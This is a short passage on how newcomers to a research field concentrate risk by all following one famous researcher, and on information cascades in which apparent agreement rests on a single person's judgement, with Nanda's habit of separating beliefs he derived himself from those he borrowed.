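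Following a researcher works well for the field only if newcomers choose different researchers. Suppose one in ten researchers has the right idea. If a hundred newcomers choose at random, about ten will end up working on it. If all hundred follow the most famous researcher, there is a 10% chance that all of them will work on it and a 90% chance that none will. Popular explainers push newcomers towards following the same person, because one book or channel can reach most of a generation.

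Nanda worries about a related problem. He might work on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob doubts Alice's judgement, but he sees two people who agree and joins them. Charlie then sees three people who agree, although all three views rest on Alice's judgement. To avoid this, Nanda tries to tell people which of his beliefs he has worked out for himself and which he has taken from someone else.
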